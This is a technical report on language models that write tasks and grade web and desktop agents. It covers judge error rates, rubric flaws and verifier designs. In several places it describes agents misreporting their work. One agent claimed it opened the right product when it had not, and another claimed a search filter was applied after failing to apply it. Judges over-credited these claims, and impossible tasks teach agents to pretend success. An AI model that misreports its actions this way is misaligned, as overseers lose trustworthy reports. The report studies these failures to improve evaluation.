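# Language models that set the tasks and grade the agents: inherited errors, limits on self-improvement, and dependence on one judge

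## The training loop and the judge's place in it

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by operating software, such as by clicking through a website, editing files, running commands or tapping on a phone screen. Agents improve through practice, which requires tasks and a way to tell whether an attempt worked. In many current training pipelines, a strong language model writes the tasks, defines success and grades the agent's attempts. Researchers call a model that grades attempts a judge. The judge's grades determine which behaviour the agent learns to repeat, so a grading error can teach the agent to behave wrongly.

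### Agents and trajectories

A typical request for a web agent is to find a listing for a Google Pixel phone on a classifieds site and post an offer as a comment. This example comes from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models judge web agents. The agent receives the request and a view of the current page, either a screenshot or a text outline of the page's elements. It writes a line or two of reasoning and picks an action, such as typing into the search bar. The browser carries out the action and returns a new view, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every observation, the agent's reasoning and actions, the final page and any answer to the user.

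Trajectories have become long. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional computer work, the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the benchmark's first version. In one task, an expense claim, the agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount in messy receipts, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the form. Success in such a task can depend on a single field in one of hundreds of screenshots.

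### Why code and people cannot do all the grading

Code is the cleanest grader for tasks with a definite end state. After the agent stops, a programmatic checker inspects the software rather than relying on the agent's account of what it did. It tests whether the calendar entry exists, the file has the right contents or the cart holds the right items.

The labour of building tasks by hand is a problem because training uses thousands of them. Thirty computer science graduate students spent about 2,400 hours building the 300 tasks described in *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) and another 400 hours double-checking them. That is roughly nine hours a task, which covers the request, the starting state, the checker, and trials to confirm that the checker accepts a correct solution and rejects a wrong one.

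Checkers also make mistakes. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a checker that looks only at the waypoints would accept a driving route. Checkers often reject correct answers too. If an agent is asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, it may answer in a full sentence that it is Acadia National Park, and a rule that requires an exact match with the park's name will fail it. Lù and colleagues found that the official rules of the benchmarks they studied recognised only 55.9% of the attempts that experts counted as successes.

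Some criteria cannot be checked by code at all. *OpenComputer* (2026), a project built around hard-coded checks for desktop tasks, set aside 17 generated tasks because each had at least one criterion, such as layout or geometry, that required looking at the screen. Code also cannot check whether an email suits its context.

People can do all of this, but slowly. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had annotators label agents' trajectories step by step, which took 5 to 20 hours per task and more than 5,000 hours for 305 tasks. The study's best judge model did the labelling for about $250 in usage fees. A plain pass or fail takes less work than step-by-step labels, but someone still has to go through the record. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a set of long recordings of people working at computers, a first review took 1.7 hours per recording. At that pace, 10,000 attempts would occupy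 one full-time reviewer for more than eight years, while a training run keeps producing new attempts and needs them graded within minutes or hours.

### From judging chat answers to judging agents

Language models first took over grading in a simpler setting, the evaluation of chat assistants. By 2023 these assistants were giving open-ended answers that no rule could score, and the older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, were of little use. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked whether a strong model could replace human raters. They found that GPT-4's preferences between two answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

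The same study listed the first known weaknesses. Judges tended to favour whichever answer came first, and longer answers over shorter ones. There were hints that they also favoured their own answers, but too little data to be sure. In mathematics, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt. Seeing the wrong answer misled it even on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked directly. With a reference solution, the count fell to 3 of 20.

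A year later, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to trajectories in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*. In most of their experiments, the judge received the request, the list of actions and only the last screenshot, because models of the time gained nothing from seeing more. Its verdicts agreed with handwritten tests or human graders in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the setting. For iPhone tasks, which had no training data, the team let an agent practise and then trained it on the attempts that the judge approved. The agent's performance rose by around 75% in relative terms.

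The judge's job changed when training moved from chat to agents. A judge that compares two chat answers states a preference based on the text it is given, whereas a judge of agents has to determine what happened in a shop, a mailbox or a file system, and the trajectory may not contain the deciding evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of judge that opens files or queries the live software before it decides. Until Lù and colleagues measured judges directly by having experts label 1,302 trajectories, developers of these training methods mostly inferred that a judge was good because the trained agent improved.

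### One task through the loop

One of those trajectories shows the whole cycle. The request was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box from an online shop. People wrote this task, but in an automated pipeline a model would browse the shop and write the request. It would often also write a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "the product is the cheapest that qualifies" and "the order has gone through".

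The agent then attempts the task. In the recorded case, it found the right product, a box of Cocoa Puffs, put it in the cart and stopped there, telling the user what it had found.

Next the judge receives the request and the trajectory and returns a verdict. Here the judge passed the attempt and wrongly stated that the agent had purchased the cereal.

The simpler of the two training methods is filtered fine-tuning. Developers collect many trajectories, discard those that the judge failed, and train the model, known as the policy, to imitate the rest, for example by producing the same click when given the same request and page. The policy learns to copy every step of a passed trajectory, so the cereal attempt would teach it to stop at the cart when asked to buy something.

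Even with a perfect judge, a policy trained by imitation learns only from the situations in its examples, and one wrong click can take it to a page that no example covers. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through screens, notes that in the worst case the accumulated error grows with the square of the number of steps.

Reinforcement learning lets the policy learn from its own new attempts, including failures. Training converts the judge's verdict into a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It then makes the actions in high-reward attempts more likely and those in low-reward attempts less likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization, has the policy try the same task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the policy tries the cereal task eight times and the judge passes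 two attempts. The average reward is 0.25, so each passed attempt scores +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. The standard method then rescales these scores by their spread. If the judge passes or fails all eight, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task, regardless of how good the attempts were.

The reward usually arrives only at the end of a trajectory. Hu and colleagues put typical trajectories at 50 to 200 steps, so one verdict can make a long chain of actions more or less likely, even though some of them helped, some did nothing and some did harm.

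Current systems combine these parts differently. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a full loop in which the policy first imitates approved trajectories and then trains by reinforcement learning, with code grading the last stage. In *Agent-R²* (2026), a judge scores finished office documents against rubrics, and those scores are the reward. *QUEST* (2026) extends the approach to long research questions, using a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write both the questions and the grading rubrics.

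### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can pass a failed attempt or fail a successful one, and the two mistakes do different damage. The table shows a hypothetical batch of 100 attempts, graded by both a judge and a careful human expert.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Attempt failed | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that the judge passes, here 15 of 60, or 25%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful attempts that it fails, here 5 of 40, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of passed attempts that succeeded, here 35 of 50, or 70%.

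In filtered fine-tuning, the judge's precision matters most because the attempts it passes become the training set. At 70% precision, three in ten of the agent's training examples are failed attempts. False negatives do less harm because they discard good examples, and the developer has to collect more.

Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If *s* is the agent's true success rate, then

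precision = *s*(1 − FNR) / [*s*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *s*)FPR].

If the same judge, with the same two error rates, grades 100 attempts at harder tasks and only 8 of them succeed, it passes 7 of the 8 successes and 23 of the 92 failures. Precision drops to 7 in 30, about 23%. A judge that worked well on easy tasks can therefore let more failures than successes into the training set when the tasks get harder, even though its error rates haven't changed.

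Plain agreement between judge and expert hides this. In the table they agree on 80 attempts out of 100, but a judge that passed half of all attempts at random would agree with the expert on 50. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the harder batch, a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would agree with the expert 92% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

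All of these figures treat the expert's label as the truth, but experts disagree. When Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label part of their data, the two annotators agreed on success in 89.3% of cases. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and must then decide whether a table booked through OpenTable counts when the user had named Resy. It helps to distinguish two kinds of mistake. The judge that mistook a full cart for a purchase made a verdict error, because it was wrong about whether the attempt met the criterion. The checker that would accept a driving route contains a specification error. Its criterion does not express what the user wanted, so applying it perfectly would not help.

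### With a stronger model and without one

How much an agent can improve in this loop depends on how capable the judge is relative to the agent. When the judge, or the model that produced the example trajectories, is more capable than the agent, the process is distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), for example, a Gemini 3 Pro judge filtered a teacher model's attempts down to 2,322 trajectories for training a student. Distillation can also happen through verdicts alone, when an agent trains on its own attempts but a stronger model picks which ones to keep.

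In the strict sense, self-improvement involves no model stronger than the policy being trained. The policy, or another model at its level, writes the tasks and does the grading. The literature often uses the term more loosely, for any agent that trains on its own experience, which can make ability gained from a stronger model look like the agent's own achievement.

A company that trains the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to use as a judge, so it is unclear where a good enough judge would come from. One reason for optimism is that checking a task is often easier than doing it. Confirming that an order went through takes one look at the right page, while finding the cheapest qualifying cereal requires searching the whole aisle. One reason for caution is that GPT-4 had trouble grading answers to sums that it could do itself.

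Relying on one judge can also leave errors undetected. Suppose the model that writes the cereal task takes "buy" to mean "put in the cart". When the same model judges the attempts, it will probably pass those that stop at the cart. The agent will then learn to stop there, and no other part of the loop will detect the mistake.

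## How a model writes tasks and success criteria

A model that misreads "buy" introduces the error when it writes the task, before any agent attempts it. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* describes this writing step in detail. Its pipeline, Agent-as-Annotators, copies the way people design tasks, carry them out and check the results when they build benchmarks for web agents, but uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro for all three jobs.

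### From a persona to a training example

The work uses the six websites of WebArena, a standard benchmark for web agents: a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's administration panel, an encyclopedia and a map. A language model first invents 250 personas, each with a job, skills and hobbies. One is Liam O'Connor, a graphic designer who takes photographs on film and likes street art. Gemini then explores each site as each persona, taking 10 to 20 steps each time, for a total of 1,500 explorations.

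Gemini writes two tasks from each exploration. Its instructions, which the team adapted from those for WebArena's human writers, call for tasks that take several actions and discourage generic ones such as opening an account. Because Gemini has just seen the site, it can refer to posts, products and repositories that exist there. For each task, it also writes an evaluation hint, a short description of what success would look like. For O'Connor, the task was to find a forum post about urban exploration and reply with a comment on the value of texture and grit. According to the hint, the comment had to appear on the post's page.

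Gemini then attempts the task on a freshly reset copy of the site. It sees only the request, not the persona, the exploration or the hint, so it cannot work backwards from the success criterion. Finally, it judges the attempt using the request with the hint attached, the agent's actions and reasoning, a text outline of the last page, and the first and last screenshots. Before giving a verdict, it must say whether the agent repeated itself without making progress, caused side effects or took an indirect route. The designers chose this order so that the judge would look for problems first.

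The judge passed an attempt at 2,322 of the 3,000 tasks, and these attempts averaged seven steps. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on the passing attempts. Its success rate on 381 WebArena test tasks rose from 31.0% to 41.5%, while Gemini itself scored 51.2%. On basic tasks in ServiceNow, business software that was not in its training data, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 51.5%. People wrote the WebArena test tasks, and code graded both tests, so the measured gains do not rely on Gemini grading its own work.

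Gemini judged 77% of its attempts at its own tasks successful, while WebArena's code passed 51.2% of its attempts at human-written tasks for the same sites. Gemini's tasks may have been easier, its judging may have been lenient, and WebArena's checkers may have rejected some correct answers. The gap varies a lot by site. In the shop, Gemini scored 81% on its own tasks and 34% on WebArena's, but on the forum it scored 69% on its own and 75% on WebArena's. The team did not compare the judge's verdicts with human labels, so the false positive rate is unknown.

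### What the filter and the hints added

To find out which parts of the pipeline mattered, the team trained the same student on different selections of the data.

| Training data | Trajectories | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 31.0% |
| Passed attempts, judged without hints | 600 | 35.4% |
| Passed attempts, judged with hints | 600 | 37.8% |
| Passed attempts, judged with hints | 715 | 37.0% |
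| Passed attempts, judged with hints | 1,430 | 40.2% |
| All passed attempts, judged with hints | 2,322 | 41.5% |
| All attempts, without a filter | 2,999 | 37.0% |

Even without a filter, the student gained 6 points, more than half of the full improvement. Much of the benefit therefore came from imitating a stronger model, regardless of how the judge graded the attempts. But the filter clearly helped, because the student learned as much from 715 passed attempts as from all 2,999 attempts. The 677 failures in the full set roughly cancelled the benefit of about 1,600 additional passed attempts.

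The evidence for the hints is weaker. When Gemini judged the attempts again without them, 632 of 2,968 verdicts changed. Of these, 144 went from pass to fail, so the other 488 must have gone from fail to pass. The hints therefore made the judge stricter overall. The paper describes the 144 as false positives that the hints helped to catch. This is backwards, because those attempts passed when the judge had the hints. A stricter judge isn't necessarily more accurate, and without human labels the only test is how well the student learns. With 600 trajectories each, hints raised the student's score by 2.4 points, or about nine test tasks. The student trained on 600 trajectories also scored 0.8 points higher than the one trained on 715, which suggests that small differences in this table are noise.

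### What the task writer gets to see

Exploring a site before writing tasks for it takes many model calls. Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025) skip that step in *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* so they can cover far more sites. In their pipeline, InSTA, the task writer is given only a site's web address and either writes a task or marks the site as unsuitable. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, can process a million addresses this way in 14 hours on 16 graphics processors. The filter left 150,000 sites, about a thousand times as many as earlier datasets covered.

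To check whether the tasks were possible, the team had people try them on 100 sites. They could complete 89% of the tasks written by Gemini 1.5 Pro and 75% of those written by Llama 3.1 70B. They could complete only 54% of the tasks written by human annotators, largely because the annotators didn't know the more obscure sites. So a model can often predict what a site is for from its address, and more accurately than a person can.

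InSTA also uses models to attempt the tasks and judge the attempts. Its Llama-based agents solved 16.7% of the tasks, according to a judge whose verdicts were correct for 82.6% of attempts. When successes are this rare, the judge's precision can be low. Impossible tasks make the problem worse, because every pass on one is a false positive, and the agent learns to pretend that it has done something it could not do.

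Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues at Apple argue in *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) that a model working from general knowledge writes generic tasks, with no guarantee that an agent can do them or that anyone can check them. Their system, AutoPlay, has a model explore an app over several rounds, using summaries of earlier rounds to find new screens. Another model call turns the screens into tasks, which can include details such as the names and dates of events already in a calendar. AutoPlay produced 20,000 tasks for 20 Android apps and 10,000 for 13 desktop programs. A model verifier chose which attempts to train on and later supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Training on the chosen attempts raised success rates by up to 20.0% on phones and 10.9% on desktops, and reinforcement learning added another 5.7%.

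*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's small web agent of that name and the pipeline behind it. About 28% of the training tasks start from web pages in chosen categories, such as a cinema listing. A model infers what visitors to the page would want, drafts several tasks and ranks them. Another 67% come from agents exploring random sites, and the rest are variations on existing tasks. The developers require each task from the chosen pages to be unambiguous, useful, possible without a login and verifiable by a model. Before they enforced these rules, up to 29% of the proposed tasks were impossible to complete or verify. These included requests for phone calls, requests for flights without a destination, and instructions to "read" blogs with no question about them.

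### Tasks fixed in advance and labels added afterwards

A pipeline can avoid infeasible tasks by letting the agent act first and writing the request afterward. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* compares its own pipeline with two earlier ones that work this way, NNetNav and Explorer. An agent wanders through a site, and a model then describes what it did as if a user had asked for it. If the agent sorted a forum by date and opened the top post, the request might be "open the newest post". If the request is accurate, the task is feasible because the agent has already done it, and aimless clicking becomes usable training data.

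The drawback is that the success criterion comes from the attempt itself. Suppose the agent put some cereal in the cart without comparing prices, and the label writer turned this into a request for the cheapest cereal. Unless a judge notices that the agent never checked the prices, the agent learns to handle such requests without comparing them. A label written afterwards also cannot show that the agent can pursue a goal, because the agent did not have that goal when it acted.

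When the task comes first, the writer can define success before seeing what the agent did, so evaluation hints are only possible in this order. The record of an exploration can also be used for many tasks. AutoPlay writes several requests using one record as background information, whereas adding a label afterwards gives one request per record.

Fara-7B's exploring agents each draft a request from the first page they see, start working on it and revise it at every step to suit what they find. These revisions make the task more realistic. A separate system of agents then has to complete the finished request from the beginning, and it can still fail.

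### Easy tasks and missing tasks

Tasks that grow out of exploration tend to be short. In Awadallah and colleagues' data, successful attempts at them took five or six actions on average, while buying a single item took about 10, comparing prices between shops 32, and working through a shopping list 51. Filtering tilts the data further towards easy tasks. The verifiers passed 43% of all attempts in the largest set of exploration tasks but only 3% of attempts to find flights, or 11% when the agents used a commercial browser service that worked better on such sites. About 70% of the 145,000 training trajectories came from exploration tasks. An agent trained on this mixture gets much more practice at short tasks than at the long ones that people would most like to hand over.

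Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails are also useless for reinforcement learning. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model to write new tasks while the agent trains. When the agent has mastered a task, a model writes a harder version that tests the same rule. When the agent never succeeds, a model looks for the step where the agent goes wrong and builds a simpler task around it. In a banking simulation, for example, an agent kept failing a task that involved a locked debit card because it told the customer that express delivery of the replacement was free. The simpler version involved only the replacement card. Agents trained this way scored 2.5 to 5.0 points higher in simulated banking, retail and airline work than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks.

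Tasks that nobody wrote are harder to notice. Fara-7B's pipeline stops an attempt before the agent enters personal data, pays or sends a message without the user's approval. This is sensible on live websites, but the developers acknowledge that the training data contains nothing beyond those points and that the agent may behave unexpectedly there.

The Agent-as-Annotators student seems to have a gap of this kind too. A harder ServiceNow test includes 26 impossible tasks, where the agent should report the problem. Gemini handled half of them correctly, and the trained student handled none. This is probably because Gemini wrote its tasks around what the sites could do and the filter kept only attempts that looked complete, so the student rarely saw an agent give up for good reason. More data from the same source may not help much. Going from 285 to 715 trajectories raised the student's WebArena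 score by 5.0 points, but the last 892 added only 1.3.

Agent-as-Annotators uses personas to widen the range of requests. In principle they add variety, since a data scientist and a designer want different things from a code-hosting site. But the team never trained a student on tasks written without personas, so it is unclear how much the personas contribute.

### How rubrics go wrong

A hint of a sentence or two leaves many of the success criteria for a long task unspecified, so many pipelines have a model write a rubric instead. Fara-7B's pipeline uses a rubric in one of its three verifiers, which are all prompted language models. The alignment verifier reads only text and checks whether the actions and the answer fit the request. The rubric verifier awards points for each criterion and passes attempts that earn at least 80% of the points. The multimodal verifier selects the most informative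 screenshots and compares them with the final answer, so it can catch invented details such as a calorie count that never appeared on the page. The three verifiers add about five cents to a total cost of roughly $1 per trajectory.

The verifiers' decisions matched human judgments in 83.3% of cases. They passed 16.7% of the attempts that people rated as failures and failed 18.4% of those that people rated as successes. These rates are averages and cannot hold for every kind of task. In the largest exploration set, the verifiers passed about 93% of the attempts that ran to the end or exceeded their budget. If they had failed 18.4% of the successful attempts in that set, they would have passed at most 82% overall, even if every attempt had succeeded.

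Another flaw in Fara-7B's rubric verifier is that it reads the attempt, writes the criteria and awards the points in a single step. Rosset and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Fara-7B, found the same flaw in an early version of their own verifier. The model tended to write lenient criteria that the agent had already met, or criteria that described what the agent had done rather than what the user had asked for. If an agent stopped at the cart, for example, such a model might write "finds a suitable cereal" and "adds it to the cart", and award full marks for both. They now have the model write the rubric from the request alone and score the attempt in a separate step.

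Separating the two steps does not prevent the model from inventing criteria. One request was to find a live music event on Eventbrite, a ticketing site, and then find songs by the artists on Spotify. In its rubric, the model also required ticket information, a link to the event and Spotify links, none of which the user had mentioned. Criteria like these lower the score of an agent that did everything the user asked. If the real criteria are worth 10 points and the model invents three more worth a point each, an agent that meets only the real criteria earns 10 out of 13, or 77%, and fails if the pass mark is 80%.

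Criteria can also depend on each other, so an agent can lose points several times for one mistake. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to list the members of two boy bands and report the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and looked up his net worth. Their rubric deducts points for the wrong name but not for the search that followed, because the search was reasonable given that name. This kind of score measures how well the agent worked. It cannot replace a verdict on the result, because the user still ends up with the wrong answer.

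Requests with a fallback need similar care. If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, a rubric that gives equal points for each would award an agent only half marks for buying the right kind. To avoid this, Rosset and colleagues' scorer leaves the criterion that does not apply out of both the points earned and the points available.

A rubric can also leave things out. One agent, asked to compare delivery options for a car part, also added the part to the shopping cart. No list written in advance can name every unwanted action, so the Universal Verifier goes through the trajectory again to look for side effects.

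Writing the criteria as code makes them less vague but does not remove these errors. In *QUEST*, a model writes a tree of criteria for each research question with a checkable answer, and another model turns the tree into a program that scores the answer. Four graduate students inspected 50 of these programs. Two did not run properly, and six contained errors in the criteria. Some of the six added requirements that were not in the task, some checked an answer's wording but not whether it was true, and some had no rule for answers without sources.

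For open-ended reports, even reasonable criteria may fail to tell good work from bad. When QUEST's judge rated each criterion as unmet, partly met or met, about half of all reports scored close to the maximum. The team then had the judge decide whether each report was better or worse than one by a stronger model, and nearly every report lost. Neither version gave the agent much to learn from. In the final version, the judge scores both reports side by side from 0 to 10 on every criterion, so a report that loses narrowly can still earn some reward.

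### Why a better grader cannot repair a wrong criterion

Specification errors limit how accurate any grader can be. Suppose an agent tries 100 times to buy cereal. It completes the purchase in 30 attempts, stops with the right cereal in the cart in 20, and fails in some other way in 50. If the criterion is "the right cereal is in the cart" and a completed purchase also counts, a grader that applies it perfectly passes 50 attempts. Only 30 of those did what the user wanted, so the grader's precision is 60%. A stronger model, a sharper screenshot or a second grader would not change this figure, because the grader already applies the criterion correctly.

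If a criterion gives the wrong result for 20% of attempts and the grader misapplies it in 5%, the final verdict will be wrong in at least 15%. A careless grader can even be more accurate than a careful one, because if it partly ignores the criterion and fails some attempts because nobody paid, its verdicts move closer to what the user wanted. Polling several judges doesn't help if they all apply the same written criterion.

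A grader can overrule a bad criterion by reading the original request, and Rosset and colleagues' verifier does something like this when it judges the result separately from the rubric score. The grade then depends on how well the grader reads the request, and if the same model wrote the task, it may well repeat its mistake. Overruling is harder still in Agent-as-Annotators, because the judge receives the hint as an addition to the goal. Rosset and colleagues concluded that a flawed rubric is difficult to correct later in the process, and they estimate that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of their verifier's improvement in agreement with people.

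Developers therefore try to catch bad criteria before grading starts. QUEST began with 17,000 checkable research questions and kept 5,934 after refining the criteria, checking them for consistency and removing faulty programs. An audit of 100 tasks in the final training set found that 97 of the scoring programs matched their criteria and the task, a better result than in the earlier check of 50. The team attributes the improvement to a further filter, which kept only tasks where a teacher model's attempt had received full marks. This filter removes tasks with impossible criteria, because no attempt can pass, but easily lets through tasks with criteria that are too lenient.

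SENTINEL bases its banking tasks on 698 policy documents, which are a firmer basis than the task writer's own judgment. The model that writes a task first searches these documents for the rules that decide the case and quotes them. It then invents a customer with matching records and lists the actions that a correct agent would take. The pipeline runs those actions in the simulated bank and returns any errors to the model for repair. Finally, another model compares the task with the full rules and rejects it if more than one outcome would be correct. Running the actions exposes errors such as a missing account number or a call that the software refuses, but the reviewing model has to catch any rule that the task writer misread. The method also needs a rulebook, so it does not suit requests that come without one, such as a shopper asking for the cheapest cereal.

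## How a judge reads a trajectory and how often it errs

A judge can apply a sound criterion only if it receives the necessary evidence. Few judges receive the whole trajectory, because long inputs are expensive and models overlook details in them. The parts that developers leave out determine which failures a judge can miss.

### What the judge gets to see

The judge that Pan and colleagues tested in 2024 received the actions and the last screenshot. This input is enough when the last page shows whether the task succeeded, as an order confirmation does. But it hides earlier errors that are no longer visible, such as a filter the agent forgot to set or a price it misread three pages back.

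Rosset and colleagues describe two other designs. The judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark for web agents, receives the final answer and all the screenshots, or the last 30 if there are too many, but not the list of actions. It can compare the answer with the pages but has to infer what the agent clicked and typed. The only relevant screenshot may also be hard to find among dozens of others. WebJudge, the judge for the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, rates each screenshot for relevance to the task and keeps at most five. It also receives every action, but not the final answer, because agents sometimes make up parts of their answers. Without the answer, a judge cannot tell whether the user received what the agent found. In one attempt, an agent reached the right page of New York's transit authority and found the names of the Brooklyn neighbourhood maps, but never gave them to the user.

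Even a full set of screenshots shows only part of a computer's state. A terminal window, for example, shows only the last few lines of output. *OpenComputer* graded 120 desktop attempts with both hard-coded checks that read the application's state and a language-model judge, using the same checklists. The hard-coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 attempts, and the judge matched it on 95. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual checklist items, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. Some newer judges query the software themselves to find what screenshots leave out.

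More evidence does not always make a judge more accurate. Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge the agent's actions and reasoning and varied how it saw the final page. Its precision was 64.5% with a screenshot, 61.5% with a text outline of the page, 62.1% with both, and 60.7% with neither. Seeing the final page raised precision by less than four points, so the judge seems to have based most of its verdicts on the agent's actions and reasoning.

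Judges generally give too much credit to an agent's own account of its work. In one of Lù and colleagues' cases, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product in the first row but wrote that it was the one in the second row, and the judge accepted this. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt.

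In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to make a judge pass fewer failed attempts by changing only its instructions. A model repeatedly rewrote a general rubric, and the system kept the version whose verdicts best matched the known outcomes of past attempts. On customer-service tasks, the share of failed attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. The difference is only three attempts, and the judge was a small, 7-billion-parameter model, so the result is suggestive at best.

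### The baseline from 2025

AgentRewardBench, a benchmark by Lù and colleagues, contains 1,302 trajectories from four agents working on five sets of web tasks. The most precise of the 12 judges tested was a GPT-4o judge that saw a text outline of the last page. Its precision was 69.8%, and it missed 17% of the successes.

These averages combine very different results from different kinds of task. The same judge had a precision of 94.6% on basic ServiceNow tasks but 63.0% on longer tasks in the same software. It also overrated some agents more than others. On WebArena, experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of its attempts and the open model Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%, which wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL first.

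Judges were far worse at detecting side effects, such as an unwanted purchase. When the GPT-4o mini judge reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

The judges in this benchmark used models from 2024 and early 2025, but newer models still make errors. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, a 2026 study of phone agents, judges misclassified 9% to 24% of trajectories.

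### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, designed the Universal Verifier to find the few pieces of evidence that determine whether a long attempt succeeded. One of their example tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon.

A model first writes the rubric from the request alone. The criteria here are to identify the right product, find it on Amazon, and proceed with the purchase until the agent needs the user's approval. Another model call checks whether any criteria depend on each other. The verifier then scores the attempt for the first time, using only the text of the agent's actions.

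Next, the verifier rates every screenshot from 0 to 10 for relevance to each criterion. In the face wash attempt, the tenth of the 14 screenshots gets a 10 for identifying the product, and the last gets a 10 for the purchase. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the highest-rated screenshots, typically up to five, and breaks ties in favor of later ones because they show the most recent state. WebJudge keeps five screenshots for the whole task, so a task with many requirements can end up with no evidence for some of them.

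A model then notes what each selected screenshot shows about its criterion. The verifier uses these notes to work out which conditional criteria apply and whether the rubric contains a false assumption, such as that a product was in stock.

The verifier then scores the rubric again with the visual evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the verifier goes by the screenshot. In the face wash attempt, the agent lost a point for copying the name "Cardon" as "Caron". Scoring twice helps expose invented claims, because a model that has already seen the screenshots may fill gaps in the agent's account without noticing. In another attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning system had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the summary it had opened gave 2.8%.

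A judge needs a separate rule for missing evidence. An agent fails if it names the highest-ranked team in the NHL's Western Conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions, because the missing information exists and the agent did not look at it. But an agent that finds no booking option anywhere on a business's pages is allowed to report that the business doesn't take bookings online.

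After this, the verifier searches the whole trajectory for side effects and lowers the score according to how serious they are. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned, and 80% counts as a pass. A separate step judges the outcome from the user's point of view. The process and outcome results are meant to differ when something outside the agent's control prevents it from completing the task. If the face wash is sold out and the agent clearly reports this, it can earn full marks for process, but the outcome is still a failure because the user has no face wash.

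Finally, the verifier locates each mistake and assigns it to one of 24 types. Grading an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 model calls, most run in parallel. Developers can repeat the last scoring steps and take the median score and the majority verdict.

### What the design and the model each contributed

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, two sets of attempts by Fara-7B with human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts at tasks from the WebTailBench benchmark, and outside annotators labelled 106 attempts at tasks from Online-Mind2Web. The table compares the judges' verdicts with the human outcome labels.

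| Judge | Model | FPR, 140 attempts | FNR, 140 attempts | Kappa, 140 attempts | FPR, 106 attempts | FNR, 106 attempts | Kappa, 106 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
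| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

In the first set, giving the WebVoyager judge a stronger model mostly made it stricter. The published rates imply that 81 of the 140 attempts succeeded and 59 failed. The judge passed about 27 of the failures with GPT-4o and only about 6 with GPT-5.2, but it also wrongly failed about 36 of the successes, up from about 19. WebJudge became so strict with GPT-5.2 that its agreement with people fell. The benefit of the stronger model was clearer in the second set, where the WebVoyager judge's false positive rate fell by more than half while its false negative rate rose only from 0.12 to 0.18.

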